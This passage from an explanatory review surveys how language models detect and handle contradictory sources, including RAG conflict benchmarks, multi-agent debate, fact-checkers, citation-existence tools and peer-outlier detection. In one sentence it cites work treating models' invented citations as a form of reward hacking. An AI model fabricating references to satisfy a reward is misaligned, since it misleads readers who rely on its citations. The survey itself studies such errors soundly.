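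They also had the model write conditional contradictions, in which a third document makes two others incompatible. For example, one document describes the Smith family's annual winter holiday in the tropics, and another describes how they ski every winter. Both can be true unless a third document states that the family takes only one holiday a year. The treaty dated by a king's reign was a similar case.

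Of the 1,867 sets, 62.5% contained a contradiction. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sets that contained a contradiction, and recall is the share of contradictory sets that the model flagged.

| Model | Precision, direct question | Recall, direct question | Precision, told to think step by step | Recall, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90% | 30% | 95% | 57% |
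| Claude 3 Haiku | 91% | 4% | 95% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 54% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 1% | 70% | 30% |

Even the best combination missed 43% of the contradictory sets. Telling the models to think step by step nearly doubled Claude 3 Sonnet's recall but cut Llama 3.3 70B's by more than half.

The high precision depends on how common contradictions were in the test. Claude 3 Sonnet's best result implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent sets. If only one set in 20 contained a contradiction, it would flag about 28 real contradictions and 46 false ones among 1,000 sets, and its precision would fall to 38%.

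The low recall partly reflects problems with the test. Human annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 conditional examples. In one published example, two documents about a painter are identical, and a third, about his devotion to a single pursuit, doesn't make them incompatible. Contradictions between two documents matter most for RAG, and the models were best at detecting these. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of them with the direct question, and Claude 3 Sonnet detected 83% with step-by-step reasoning. This supports the objection, although some of the synthetic contradictions were blatant. In one pair, one document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application and the other states that it isn't.

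Contradictions in real scientific papers are harder to spot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with a human evaluator who had found 13 contradictions within individual papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 caught one of the 13, and the other models caught none. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, but invented or misread two more. Gokul and colleagues found contradictions within a single document harder to detect than conflicts between documents.

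Users don't usually ask a model to look for conflicts between sources. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often models gave exactly the right answer when their sources conflicted, using test data built with GPT-4o. GPT-5.1's score fell from 87% with consistent evidence to 32% in the harder conflict setting and 52% in the other. GPT-4o's score fell from 85% to 33% and 47%, so the newer model did no better in the harder setting.

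### Responding to real search results

Cattan and colleagues tested the next steps with a benchmark called CONFLICTS. It has 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 real pages from Google Search per query. Language models wrote some of the queries, but none of the pages were altered for the test. Two annotators independently classified the results for each query and settled any differences, and a third then reviewed the classification.

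Google's short extracts often made sources seem to conflict when they did not, so the annotators had to read beyond them. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A RAG system that cuts documents into small chunks can create the same false impression of conflict.

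Some form of conflict, including complementary information, appeared in 65% of the results. This figure doesn't show how common conflicts are in ordinary searches, because Cattan and colleagues took the queries from datasets known to provoke them. Even so, they found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines demote unreliable pages. CONFLICTS therefore reveals little about how models handle a source that is simply wrong, such as the misprinted paper.

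Given definitions and examples of the five types, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 65.3% of the queries correctly, the best result among five models. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

With an ordinary RAG prompt, between 59% and 68% of responses handled the conflict appropriately. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models tested and agreed with human raters on 89 of 100 examples. The share rose by 9.0 percentage points on average when the model named the type of conflict in one step and wrote its response in the next, by 6.8 points when it did both in one step, and by 24 points when it was given the correct type.

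Having the models name the conflict first improved how they presented disagreements. On queries with a single correct answer, an average of 89.6% of responses included that answer with the ordinary prompt, and 89.3% did when the model named the conflict first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, the share of appropriate responses rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on matters of opinion, but only from 74.2% to 75.8%, or about one query, where a source was outdated or wrong. Where there was no conflict, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

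The 90% figure left little room for improvement, but it also overstates performance. A response that gives both dates for the television season counts as including the correct answer, even though it presents the wrong date as true.

Like the abstention prompts, training can make models much better at deciding whether to answer without consistently getting more answers right. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and only then answer or decline. Of their 736 test queries, 128 came with documents that did not support an answer. On a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall in declining, the untrained models scored at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.82. But the share of responses that adopted the correct answer rose in only seven of 12 combinations of model and prompt,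 which could easily be chance.

### One agent per document

A developer can also stop relying on one model to read everything together. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give each document to a separate agent, which is a copy of the same model with its own prompt. Each agent answers the question from its one document. An aggregator, another copy, reads these answers and writes a combined answer *y* with an explanation *e*. In each later round *t*, agent *i* produces a new answer

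$$r_i^{(t)}=\mathcal{L}\left(q,\,d_i,\,y^{(t-1)},\,e^{(t-1)}\right)$$

where 𝓛 is the model, *q* the question and *d*ᵢ the agent's document. An agent can therefore keep its answer or revise it after reading the combined one. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third has been altered to give 1998 for the basketball player. The aggregator should keep the first two answers, since they concern different people, and drop the third.

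Wang and Prasad's team built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.5 documents each, to test such mixtures. The supporting documents are real web passages. They made the misinformation by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a wrong one. They also used AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguous questions, and part of FaithEval, which tests resistance to altered facts. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and none of the planted wrong ones. The table compares the debate with plain RAG, in which one model reads all the documents in a single prompt.

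| Model | FaithEval, plain RAG | FaithEval, debate | AmbigDocs, plain RAG | AmbigDocs, debate | RAMDocs, plain RAG | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The debate helped every model on every dataset, though only slightly on the mixed cases in RAMDocs. The plain RAG results count against the objection, because GPT-4o mini scored lower on FaithEval when it could compare all the documents (21%) than when it had none (31%).

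The agents have the same documents and weights as the single model, so the debate's advantage must come from using them better. Separate agents also keep an answer supported by three documents from crowding out a valid answer supported by one. But they help less when several documents repeat a falsehood. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, raising the number of false documents from one to three cut plain RAG's accuracy by 46%. The debate's accuracy also fell but remained the highest.

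When two documents give different birth years for the same person, the texts may not show which is right. The agents then probably rely on parametric knowledge, and they have much more of it about a famous basketball player than about a new alloy. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a single question with ten passages and three rounds can require 30 agent answers and three combined ones.

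### Comparing passages in pairs

ConflictRAG compares the retrieved passages in pairs, so five passages require ten comparisons. A small classifier estimates whether the passages in each pair conflict, and a language model judges only the pairs for which the classifier's estimate is uncertain. The system then handles each conflict according to its type. It presents all sides of a difference of opinion and favours the latest source when the dates differ, as they do for vitamin D. For a factual contradiction, it scores the sources on qualities such as authority and recency.

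The classifier saves money but lowers accuracy. In one test of 5,000 pairs, having a language model judge every pair cost $34.00 and was right on 95.1% of them, while the two-stage method cost $12.80 and was right on 90.8%. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of passages. Gokul and colleagues point out that twenty passages form 190 pairs. The same twenty form 1,140 groups of three, which a system would need to examine to catch every conditional contradiction.

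The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three datasets. GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The middle column gives the results for a simpler alternative, a single prompt that tells the model to identify, classify and resolve any conflicts.

| Dataset | Plain RAG | Single prompt about conflicts | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
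| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

Explicit comparison raised accuracy by 18 to 20 points. The single prompt, which a developer could add in an afternoon, achieved roughly 70% of that gain. Part of ConflictRAG's remaining lead may come from grader bias toward its format, since removing the notes about conflicts from its answers lowered their scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

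These gains contrast with the flat results on CONFLICTS, probably in large part because of how the questions were chosen. NQ-Conflict uses synthetic conflicts inserted by GPT-4o. Wang and Li's team describe ConflictQA as naturally occurring, but it consists of questions whose supplied evidence contradicts what a model learned in training. There are more errors for explicit comparison to prevent in such collections than in ordinary search results, where the models in Cattan and colleagues' test already found the correct answer about nine times in ten.

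### Putting the whole corpus in the context

If a collection is small enough, a developer can skip the search and put every document in the context, so that no refuting passage is left out. Many models now accept a million tokens or more, which makes this practical for a few hundred papers, provided the model can still use the text in such a long context.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a benchmark that tests this. A program fills a database with invented facts about leases, sales visits and employees, then turns them into documents using templates, without a language model. The database supplies the correct answer to every question. The corpora hold 110 documents at 32,000 tokens, 369 at 128,000 and 637 at 200,000. About a tenth of the questions are about people or details that appear nowhere in the documents, so any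 specific answer is a fabrication.

In the first results, Qwen3 Next 80B unexpectedly fabricated answers to more of these questions at 32,000 tokens (40.9%) than at 128,000 (9.6%) or 200,000 (15.2%). Roig suspected that the shortest test had too few such questions. It had only about 11, each asked eight times, so one or two difficult ones could change the rate considerably. A larger follow-up, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), supports this explanation. The table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate in the follow-up across four randomness settings.

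| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

Qwen3 Next no longer improved with length. GLM 4.7 improved at 128,000 tokens but became far worse at 200,000. Three weaker models also fabricated much less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. However, two of them lost about ten points of overall accuracy, and the third answered fewer than 30% of questions correctly at either length. None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a fabrication rate below 10%.

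Both studies covered only open-weight models, the newest of them from 2025. The best current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may do much better. These rates are therefore a reason to test a model at the context length it will be used with, rather than a limit on what long contexts can achieve.

RIKER also doesn't test whether a model can notice contradictions between documents, the ability that matters most for the objection, because its program keeps the documents consistent with one another. Its closest test uses questions that combine facts from several documents, such as the total rent from all of one landlord's leases. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these correctly at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000, while still answering 82% of single-document questions correctly at the longer length. Noticing contradictions also requires finding every relevant document and relating the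 facts in them, so models may similarly get worse at it as the context grows.

Many collections are too large in any case. Bal and Puhan's 45,491 chunks of PubMed text could total 23 million tokens, and they are a small part of PubMed.

### How far the objection succeeds

The objection is right that RAG can compare documents, and one additional prompt may be enough to make the comparison useful. But having the documents in its context does not ensure that a model will compare them reliably. Even a perfect comparison covers only the retrieved passages, so if they all repeat the misprinted 940, ConflictRAG will correctly report that they agree.

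Comparing the passages with one another also can't catch an error that the model introduces when it writes the answer. Suppose all five passages give the alloy's strength as 540 MPa. ConflictRAG finds no conflict and passes them to the model, which writes 450 MPa. No later step compares the answer with the passages.

The debate method comes closer to such a check. From the second round on, each agent reads the combined answer alongside its own document, so an agent whose paper gives 540 could reject a draft that gives 450. But the agents have only the retrieved documents, and none of them reads the final answer, because the aggregator writes it after their last round. A model with the whole corpus in its context could compare its answer with every document, but a developer would have to add that comparison as a separate step after the answer is written.

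## Fact-checking an answer after it is written

Many systems already check an answer after the model has written it. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each and revises the claims that fail. This is the second serious objection to Xie and colleagues, whose fourth premise is that nothing checks a finished answer against the collection. *EAVer* (2026), which presents a recent checker, names FacTool (2023) and SAFE as forerunners, and both break a text into claims and collect outside evidence on each. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 studies of fact-checking with language models, all published between September 2022 and August 2025.

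How well the objection holds depends on whether the checker uses only the model itself, the passages the model already had, or documents from a new search.

### One answer, three claims

Suppose the engineer gives a model the paper with the misprint and gets this answer: "The alloy contains 6% aluminium. Its tensile strength is 940 MPa. Heat treatment lasted two hours." The paper gives the aluminium content as 4%, misprints the tensile strength as 940 MPa instead of 540 MPa, and doesn't mention heat treatment. A typical search-based checker would proceed as follows.

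1. A language model splits the answer into three claims and rewrites each to stand alone, so that "its tensile strength" becomes "the tensile strength of" the named alloy.
2. The model writes a search query for each claim. The search therefore looks for text about the claim itself, which a search on the engineer's original question might have missed.
3. An entailment check compares each claim with the search results. Two papers give the aluminium content as 4%, which refutes the first claim. The top result for the second claim is the misprinted paper, which supports it. Nothing turns up on heat treatment.
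4. The model revises the answer. It changes 6% to 4%, keeps 940 MPa, and deletes the heat treatment or marks it as unverified.

The new answer is better than the old one, and plain RAG would not have made either correction. But the new answer still contains the misprint, which is now labeled "supported".

### Asking the model again

The simplest checks use only the model itself. In Chain-of-Verification, a method from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers them and then revises. In some versions it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so that it can't copy the draft's mistakes. The method depends on the model correctly answering narrow questions about facts it got wrong in a longer text.

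Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, use a similar idea to detect errors without correcting them. Their system, ConFactCheck, picks out the names, numbers and other key facts in each sentence and turns each one into a question. One question about the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years 1978, 1986 and 2006" asks for the years. If the model now answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, the mismatch marks the years as a likely hallucination. If the answers match, a second test checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If these are nearly equal, the model was close to guessing, and ConFactCheck flags the fact anyway.

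Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on three sets of questions and one set of biographies. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ConFactCheck scored between 0.66 and 0.86 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. It had the highest score in three, tied for the highest in one, and scored below a version of SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares several sampled answers, in the other four. Its clearer advantage is that it needs fewer calls to the model. The scores are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would get a score equal to the share of items that are hallucinated, and small models get many such questions wrong.

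Like voting, a checker of this kind misses errors that the model repeats every time. ConFactCheck can use a different model to answer the questions, which should help, since Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom share such errors. But this procedure gives neither model any information from the engineer's paper.

### Checking the supplied passages

An entailment detector compares the answer with the passages in the model's context. It is the natural check for unfaithful statements and would catch both the 6% and the heat treatment.

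Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the context needed to check them. If one sentence introduces two phones and a later one reads "Its body is made of titanium", a checker given only the later sentence can't identify the phone. Rewriting the sentence to name the phone takes time and can introduce errors. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to read each sentence together with those before it. On three datasets of sentences that depend on earlier ones, the model beat the best earlier detectors by more than ten points on macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On 14 ordinary datasets, it scored 73.5 against 72.8 for the best earlier detector of similar size. Two of the first three datasets leave out sentences that the four labelling models classified differently.

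Evidence can also be spread over several passages, so a detector that reads one passage at a time can wrongly flag a supported claim. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) reports a test of a small entailment model on the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA. The model scored the support for this claim at 0.03 out of 1 when given only the statement that CityA is a capital city, and at 0.12 when given only the statement that CityA is in CountryA. With both statements together, the score rose to 0.63.

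Their detector, presented at the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, starts from separate retrieved documents and groups related pieces before checking them. It cuts the documents into chunks, links chunks with similar meanings, and merges linked chunks into groups of up to 1,024 tokens. The entailment model then gives each group *k* a support score *e*ₖ. A second model rates how relevant the group is to the answer, and the program scales these ratings into weights *r*ₖ that add up to 1. The final score is

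$$S=\sum_{k} r_k\,e_k$$

and the detector flags the answer as hallucinated unless *S* exceeds 0.4.

Yang and Huang tested the method on questions that need exactly two documents to answer. A language model wrote false answers, some of which combined correct facts wrongly. Each question was paired at random with a true or a false answer, so guessing would be right about half the time. The small entailment model was right 52.9% of the time alone and 82.4% with the grouping and weighting added, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4o. On the hardest questions, removing only the grouping step cut accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1%, so most of the gain comes from joining evidence across documents.

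Yang and Huang built that test themselves. On HaluBench, an existing benchmark, the same detector scored 70.1%, while GPT-4o scored 87.9%. They report in their abstract that the detector leads all other small detectors by more than 30%, but on their own test a small Qwen model with reasoning switched on scored 67.4%, only 15 points behind.

Some detectors measure how closely an answer resembles the retrieved passages instead of whether the passages entail it, which is riskier. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) compared the vectors of answers and passages for 5,767 responses from six older models. Across the test set, the method barely beat chance. It gave a perfect score to a hallucinated GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard because the answer's wording closely followed the passages.

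### Searching for new documents

Only a new search can add evidence the model didn't have. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Llama 3.1 8B first answers from memory and its claims are rated for reliability. If the rating is high enough, the system returns the answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted sites, and the wider web if those fail. The model discards unsuitable documents, writes a new answer from the rest and splits that answer into claims. The system then scores the claims against those documents. If the score is still too low after both searches, the user gets an apology instead of an answer.

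Haque and colleagues tested the system on 650 questions from five benchmarks. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with Llama's unaided answers. The system's win rate was highest on questions about who held a post between two dates, at 83.7%, and was 78.0% on questions about global statistics. The system still tended to make unfounded claims when a question rested on a false premise.

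These results don't show how much the final check contributed, because the unaided model had no documents and retrieval alone could explain much of the gain. The check is also narrow. Both searches use the user's question, and the system scores the new claims only on whether they are entailed by the documents used to write the new answer.

Search agents, which are models that choose what to search for next, come closer to the procedure in the alloy example. The agent in *DeepFact* (2026) reads a whole report for context, takes one claim, and writes several broad queries about it. It then queries each document it finds in more detail, and repeats the process until it judges the evidence sufficient or uses up its budget. *EAVer* trains a single model to group claims, search, and reuse evidence across a long answer, which should reduce the work of checking every claim.

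Repeated searching can make answers more accurate, as it did for GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, but it can also spread an early mistake. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an agent's memory at step *t* as a set *M*ₜ. When the agent draws an intermediate conclusion *c*ₜ, the memory becomes

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{c_t\}$$

Retrieved passages enter the same set, and the agent chooses its next query based on everything in it. Suppose the engineer's agent wrongly concludes at its second step that the alloy is also sold under a certain trade name. Its later queries use that name and return accurate documents about a different alloy, and the final answer may agree with all of them. If each conclusion has a 95% chance of being right and the agent never corrects one, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues call this risk compounding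 hallucination propagation.

The table shows which of the four kinds of error each checker can catch.

| Error | Model alone | Supplied passages | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the document | Only if the value looks odd | Yes | Yes, if the search finds that document |
| The model adds an unsupported statement | Sometimes, if its answers vary | Yes, as unsupported | Can settle whether it is true, if other documents cover it |
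| The model recalls a falsehood | Sometimes, if its answers vary | No, there are no passages | Yes, if a document refutes it |
| The model repeats a document that is wrong | Only if it knows the usual value | Only if another supplied passage disagrees | Yes, if the checker reads a second, correct document |

### Does the cited work exist?

Invented citations are the simplest errors for a search-based checker to catch, because it only has to confirm that a work with the given title, authors, venue and year exists, and large databases list most such works. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), newer models invent fewer references but still invent some. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for models without web search. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate over all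 responses, partly because it answered only about half of the requests.

During final checks for ACL 2026, the organisers found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. According to the *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* (2026), software flagged suspect references and human experts then confirmed that the works did not exist. The organisers rejected the papers regardless of whether a person or a model had made up the references, so the case doesn't show that models invented all of them.

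A database lookup is a quick corpus check for references. The tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries three scholarly databases and returns a result within seconds. If it finds a paper with the same title but different authors, that record contradicts the reference. If it finds nothing, the reference may be invented, or the databases may not list the work.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. The 33 problem references included real works cited with wrong details and works they could not find.

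| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Four of the five tools flagged more good references than bad ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms partly to gaps in the databases and partly to errors in extracting references from PDF files.

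A model can also put too much weight on a failed lookup. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) had GPT-5.1 judge references with and without access to three databases. Without lookups, it caught 83.7% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the sound ones. With up to five lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% but wrongly flagged 47.8%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 references were bad, the model with lookups would catch about 97 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 4,700 sound ones.

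There were fewer false alarms when a rule-based program checked the references first and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. Together they caught 97.4% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

Researchers disagree about whether a failed search is enough to call a citation hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches its essential details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also requires evidence, after repeated manual searches, that some of those details are fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. According to Badalova and Mayr, the method counts only the rise in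 unmatched titles above the level before language models were widely used. This accounts for real works that the databases have always lacked, but it can't identify which individual references are false.

A match isn't conclusive either. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a paper that doesn't exist. Looking up titles and authors also doesn't test whether a genuine reference supports the sentence that cites it.

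### When the first passage agrees

The engineer's fact-check missed the misprint because the checker stopped once it found support. Stopping there assumes that the collection is consistent, an assumption Semnani and colleagues criticise, and makes the check useless against errors already in the collection.

Searching on the claim can make this worse, because a query that contains "940 MPa" favours documents with the same figure, including any that copied the misprint. A neutral query about the alloy's strength would be more likely to find the paper that reports 540 MPa.

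Some checkers retrieve contradictory evidence but don't use it properly. Shen's coverage measure counts a claim as covered if one passage resembles it, even if other passages contradict it. Haque and colleagues' filter removes "contradictory information" along with irrelevant text, so it could discard the paper that exposes the misprint.

Yang and Huang's formula has a related weakness. Suppose one group of passages gives the strength as 940 MPa, with a relevance weight of 0.6 and a support score of 0.9, and another gives it as 540, with a weight of 0.4 and a support score of 0.02. Then

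$$S = 0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.02 = 0.548$$

which is above 0.4, so the detector accepts 940. Their entailment model gives similarly low scores to contradiction and irrelevance. From "I am a dog", it scored "I am a cat" at 0.023 and "You are a cat" at 0.022. The group that reports 540 therefore counts as weak support, when it is really evidence against the claim. ContextCheck avoids this particular confusion by using separate labels for contradicted and unsupported sentences, but it reads only the documents it is given.

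Xie and colleagues' argument therefore holds for prompting, chain of thought and plain RAG on their own, but not for every system that contains them. A product that searches again on each claim can catch a falsehood the model produced from memory, and sometimes an error in a source. A product described as "RAG with fact-checking" may not be able to do this, so a buyer would have to ask whether the checker uses anything beyond the passages used to write the answer, and whether it keeps searching after finding one that supports the claim.

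## Comparing outputs across a whole corpus

A fact-checker that stops at the first supporting document will accept the misprinted 940 MPa. Peer Context Outlier Detection (P-COD), from Xie and colleagues, instead compares the value from one paper with the values from similar papers. CLAIRE, from Semnani and colleagues, searches the corpus for anything that contradicts a claim, even after finding support for it. Both systems leave the final decision to a person.

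### How Peer Context Outlier Detection works

P-COD assumes that papers describing similar experiments should report similar results. It has five steps.

1. A language model reads each paper and extracts the value the user wants, such as an alloy's tensile strength.
2. An embedding model turns each paper into a vector, as in a RAG search.
3. A program finds each paper's neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
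4. The program gives each value a "surprising score", which should be high when a paper closely resembles its neighbours but reports a very different result.
5. A person checks the values with the highest scores, or those above a chosen threshold.

The score depends on how far the value is from what one would expect:

$$D_p=\frac{|x_p-y_p|}{R_p}$$

Here *x*ₚ is the value extracted from paper *p*, *y*ₚ is a reference value for the same field, and *R*ₚ is the difference between the largest and smallest values observed for that field. Suppose the reference is 540 MPa and the extracted values run from 500 to 940. The misprinted value of 940 then has a deviation of 400/440, or 0.91, while a value of 550 has a deviation of 10/440, or 0.02.

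The program combines this deviation with the similarity between the paper and each of its neighbours:

$$S_p=\sum_{p'\in\mathcal{N}(p)} w_v\cdot\cos\!\big(\mathrm{emb}(p),\mathrm{emb}(p')\big)+w_e\cdot D_p$$

𝒩(*p*) is the set of neighbours, emb(*p*) is the paper's vector, and *w*ᵥ and *w*ₑ are the weights given to similarity and deviation.

Dividing by the range puts fields with different units on one scale, but it also lets one extreme error hide others. If the model records a breaking load of 54,000 newtons as a strength, the range grows to 53,500 and the deviation of the misprinted 940 falls from 0.91 to less than 0.01. A person would catch the 54,000 at once, but the 940 would stand out again only after the program recalculated the scores.

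### Why the score can rank values wrongly

Xie and colleagues want a high score only when similarity and deviation are both high, but their formula adds the two, so a value can score highly on similarity alone. The formula also sums the contributions of all neighbours without dividing by their number, which favours papers in crowded fields. The table shows the effect when both weights are 1, every neighbour has a similarity of 0.9, and the program adds the deviation once for each neighbour.

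| Value | Neighbours | Deviation | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal value, well-studied alloy | 24 | 0 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Extreme outlier, little-studied alloy | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Extreme outlier, well-studied alloy | 24 | 1 | 45.6 | 21.6 |

A person working down the list would have to check every normal value for the well-studied alloy before reaching the outlier for the little-studied one. Multiplying similarity by deviation ranks the outlier above the normal value. So does averaging over the neighbours, which gives 0.9 for the normal value and 1.9 for the outlier. Raising the weight on deviation above about 3.4 would also work for this pair, but the weight required depends on how many neighbours each paper has.

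This flaw did not show up in the test corpora because their clusters of related papers were the same size. If every paper has 24 neighbours with a similarity of about 0.9, the similarity term adds about 21.6 to every score and the ranking depends only on deviation. In real literature, cluster sizes vary, from three papers on some alloys to hundreds on others.

### What the experiments tested

Xie and colleagues planted wrong values in synthetic papers from six fields, including physics, biology and materials science, and reported a precision of up to 98%.

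In the first experiment, a quarter of 168 items had planted errors. P-COD flagged 53 items, including all 42 with errors, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 42/53, or 79.2%. The 98% is recall from another experiment, in which P-COD detected 49 of 50 planted errors in computer science papers. Precision also depends on how many correct values P-COD flagged.

P-COD's precision would be lower in a corpus with fewer errors. In the first experiment, it wrongly flagged 11 of 126 normal items, or 8.7%. At the same rates, if 200 of 10,000 values were wrong, it would flag all 200 and about 860 correct ones, for a precision of about 19%. That might still be useful, since a person would check about 1,060 values instead of 10,000.

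The planted errors were also easy to find. In the first experiment, they were three to five times outside the normal range, whereas the misprint of 940 is only 1.7 times the true value and misreading 540 as 450 changes it by a sixth. Since the normal ranges were fixed in advance, a program could have caught the planted values by checking each one against its range, without looking at any other paper. The experiments are therefore a weak test of whether comparing similar papers helps find errors.

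None of these errors came from a model misreading a real paper. Xie and colleagues also left RAG out of their comparisons, although they criticise it in their introduction. Their results show that P-COD can detect large planted errors, but not that it would improve a working extraction system.

### Why not reread the paper?

Rereading a paper seems a more direct way to catch a misreading than comparing it with other papers, since a second look should expose the mistake. It also avoids the risk of mistaking an unusual but correct result for an error.

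Several of the same researchers chose rereading for another system, described in *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o mini extracted data from each paper ten times, and the program discarded any data point that appeared in fewer than three attempts. It kept 14 data points about tungsten from 64 papers on metals under helium irradiation. The researchers checked by hand those that had appeared more than three times, and all were correct. They do not report how many correct values the program discarded.

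A larger test on real papers also favours rereading, with important exceptions. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) gave 18 papers to seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The papers, some from the 1980s, reported measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. Each model read each paper five times and extracted seven fields, such as the temperature and the binding strength.

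Across all models and fields, 76.4% of the extracted values were correct in all five readings, 19.2% were correct in some, and 4.4% were wrong every time. Repeated reading can therefore expose about four-fifths of the values that a model got wrong at least once. The researchers recommend taking the majority answer from five readings. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored between 78% and 80% in four of its readings and 95% in the other, while its majority answers scored 89%.

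Comparing several models also helped. Romanov and colleagues found errors, including a wrong conversion factor, in the human-made dataset they used as the answer key because almost all the models disagreed with it. Like P-COD, this comparison looks for disagreement, but between readings of one paper instead of between papers.

P-COD is also poorly suited to catching the kinds of error they found. The two measures of binding strength were correct in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the models identified the biological preparation correctly in only 80.7%. The models usually found the right number but sometimes attached it to the wrong experiment. P-COD compares numbers, so it cannot score a wrong preparation, and the number itself may look normal.

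*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers that AI research agents misattribute in the papers they write. It points out that these numbers do exist in the agents' experimental outputs, so a program that only checks whether a value is present will accept them. Careless rereading would miss such errors too, so the second reading has to establish what the number measures.

Rereading less text at a time also helps. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the models that found at most one of 13 known contradictions in full papers did far better when the researchers isolated the relevant text, with GPT-5 finding 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano nine. But in practice, someone first has to know which passages to isolate. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and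 colleagues (2026) narrow the search by deleting each contradictory sentence the model finds and having it read the rest again. Both studies look only within one document.

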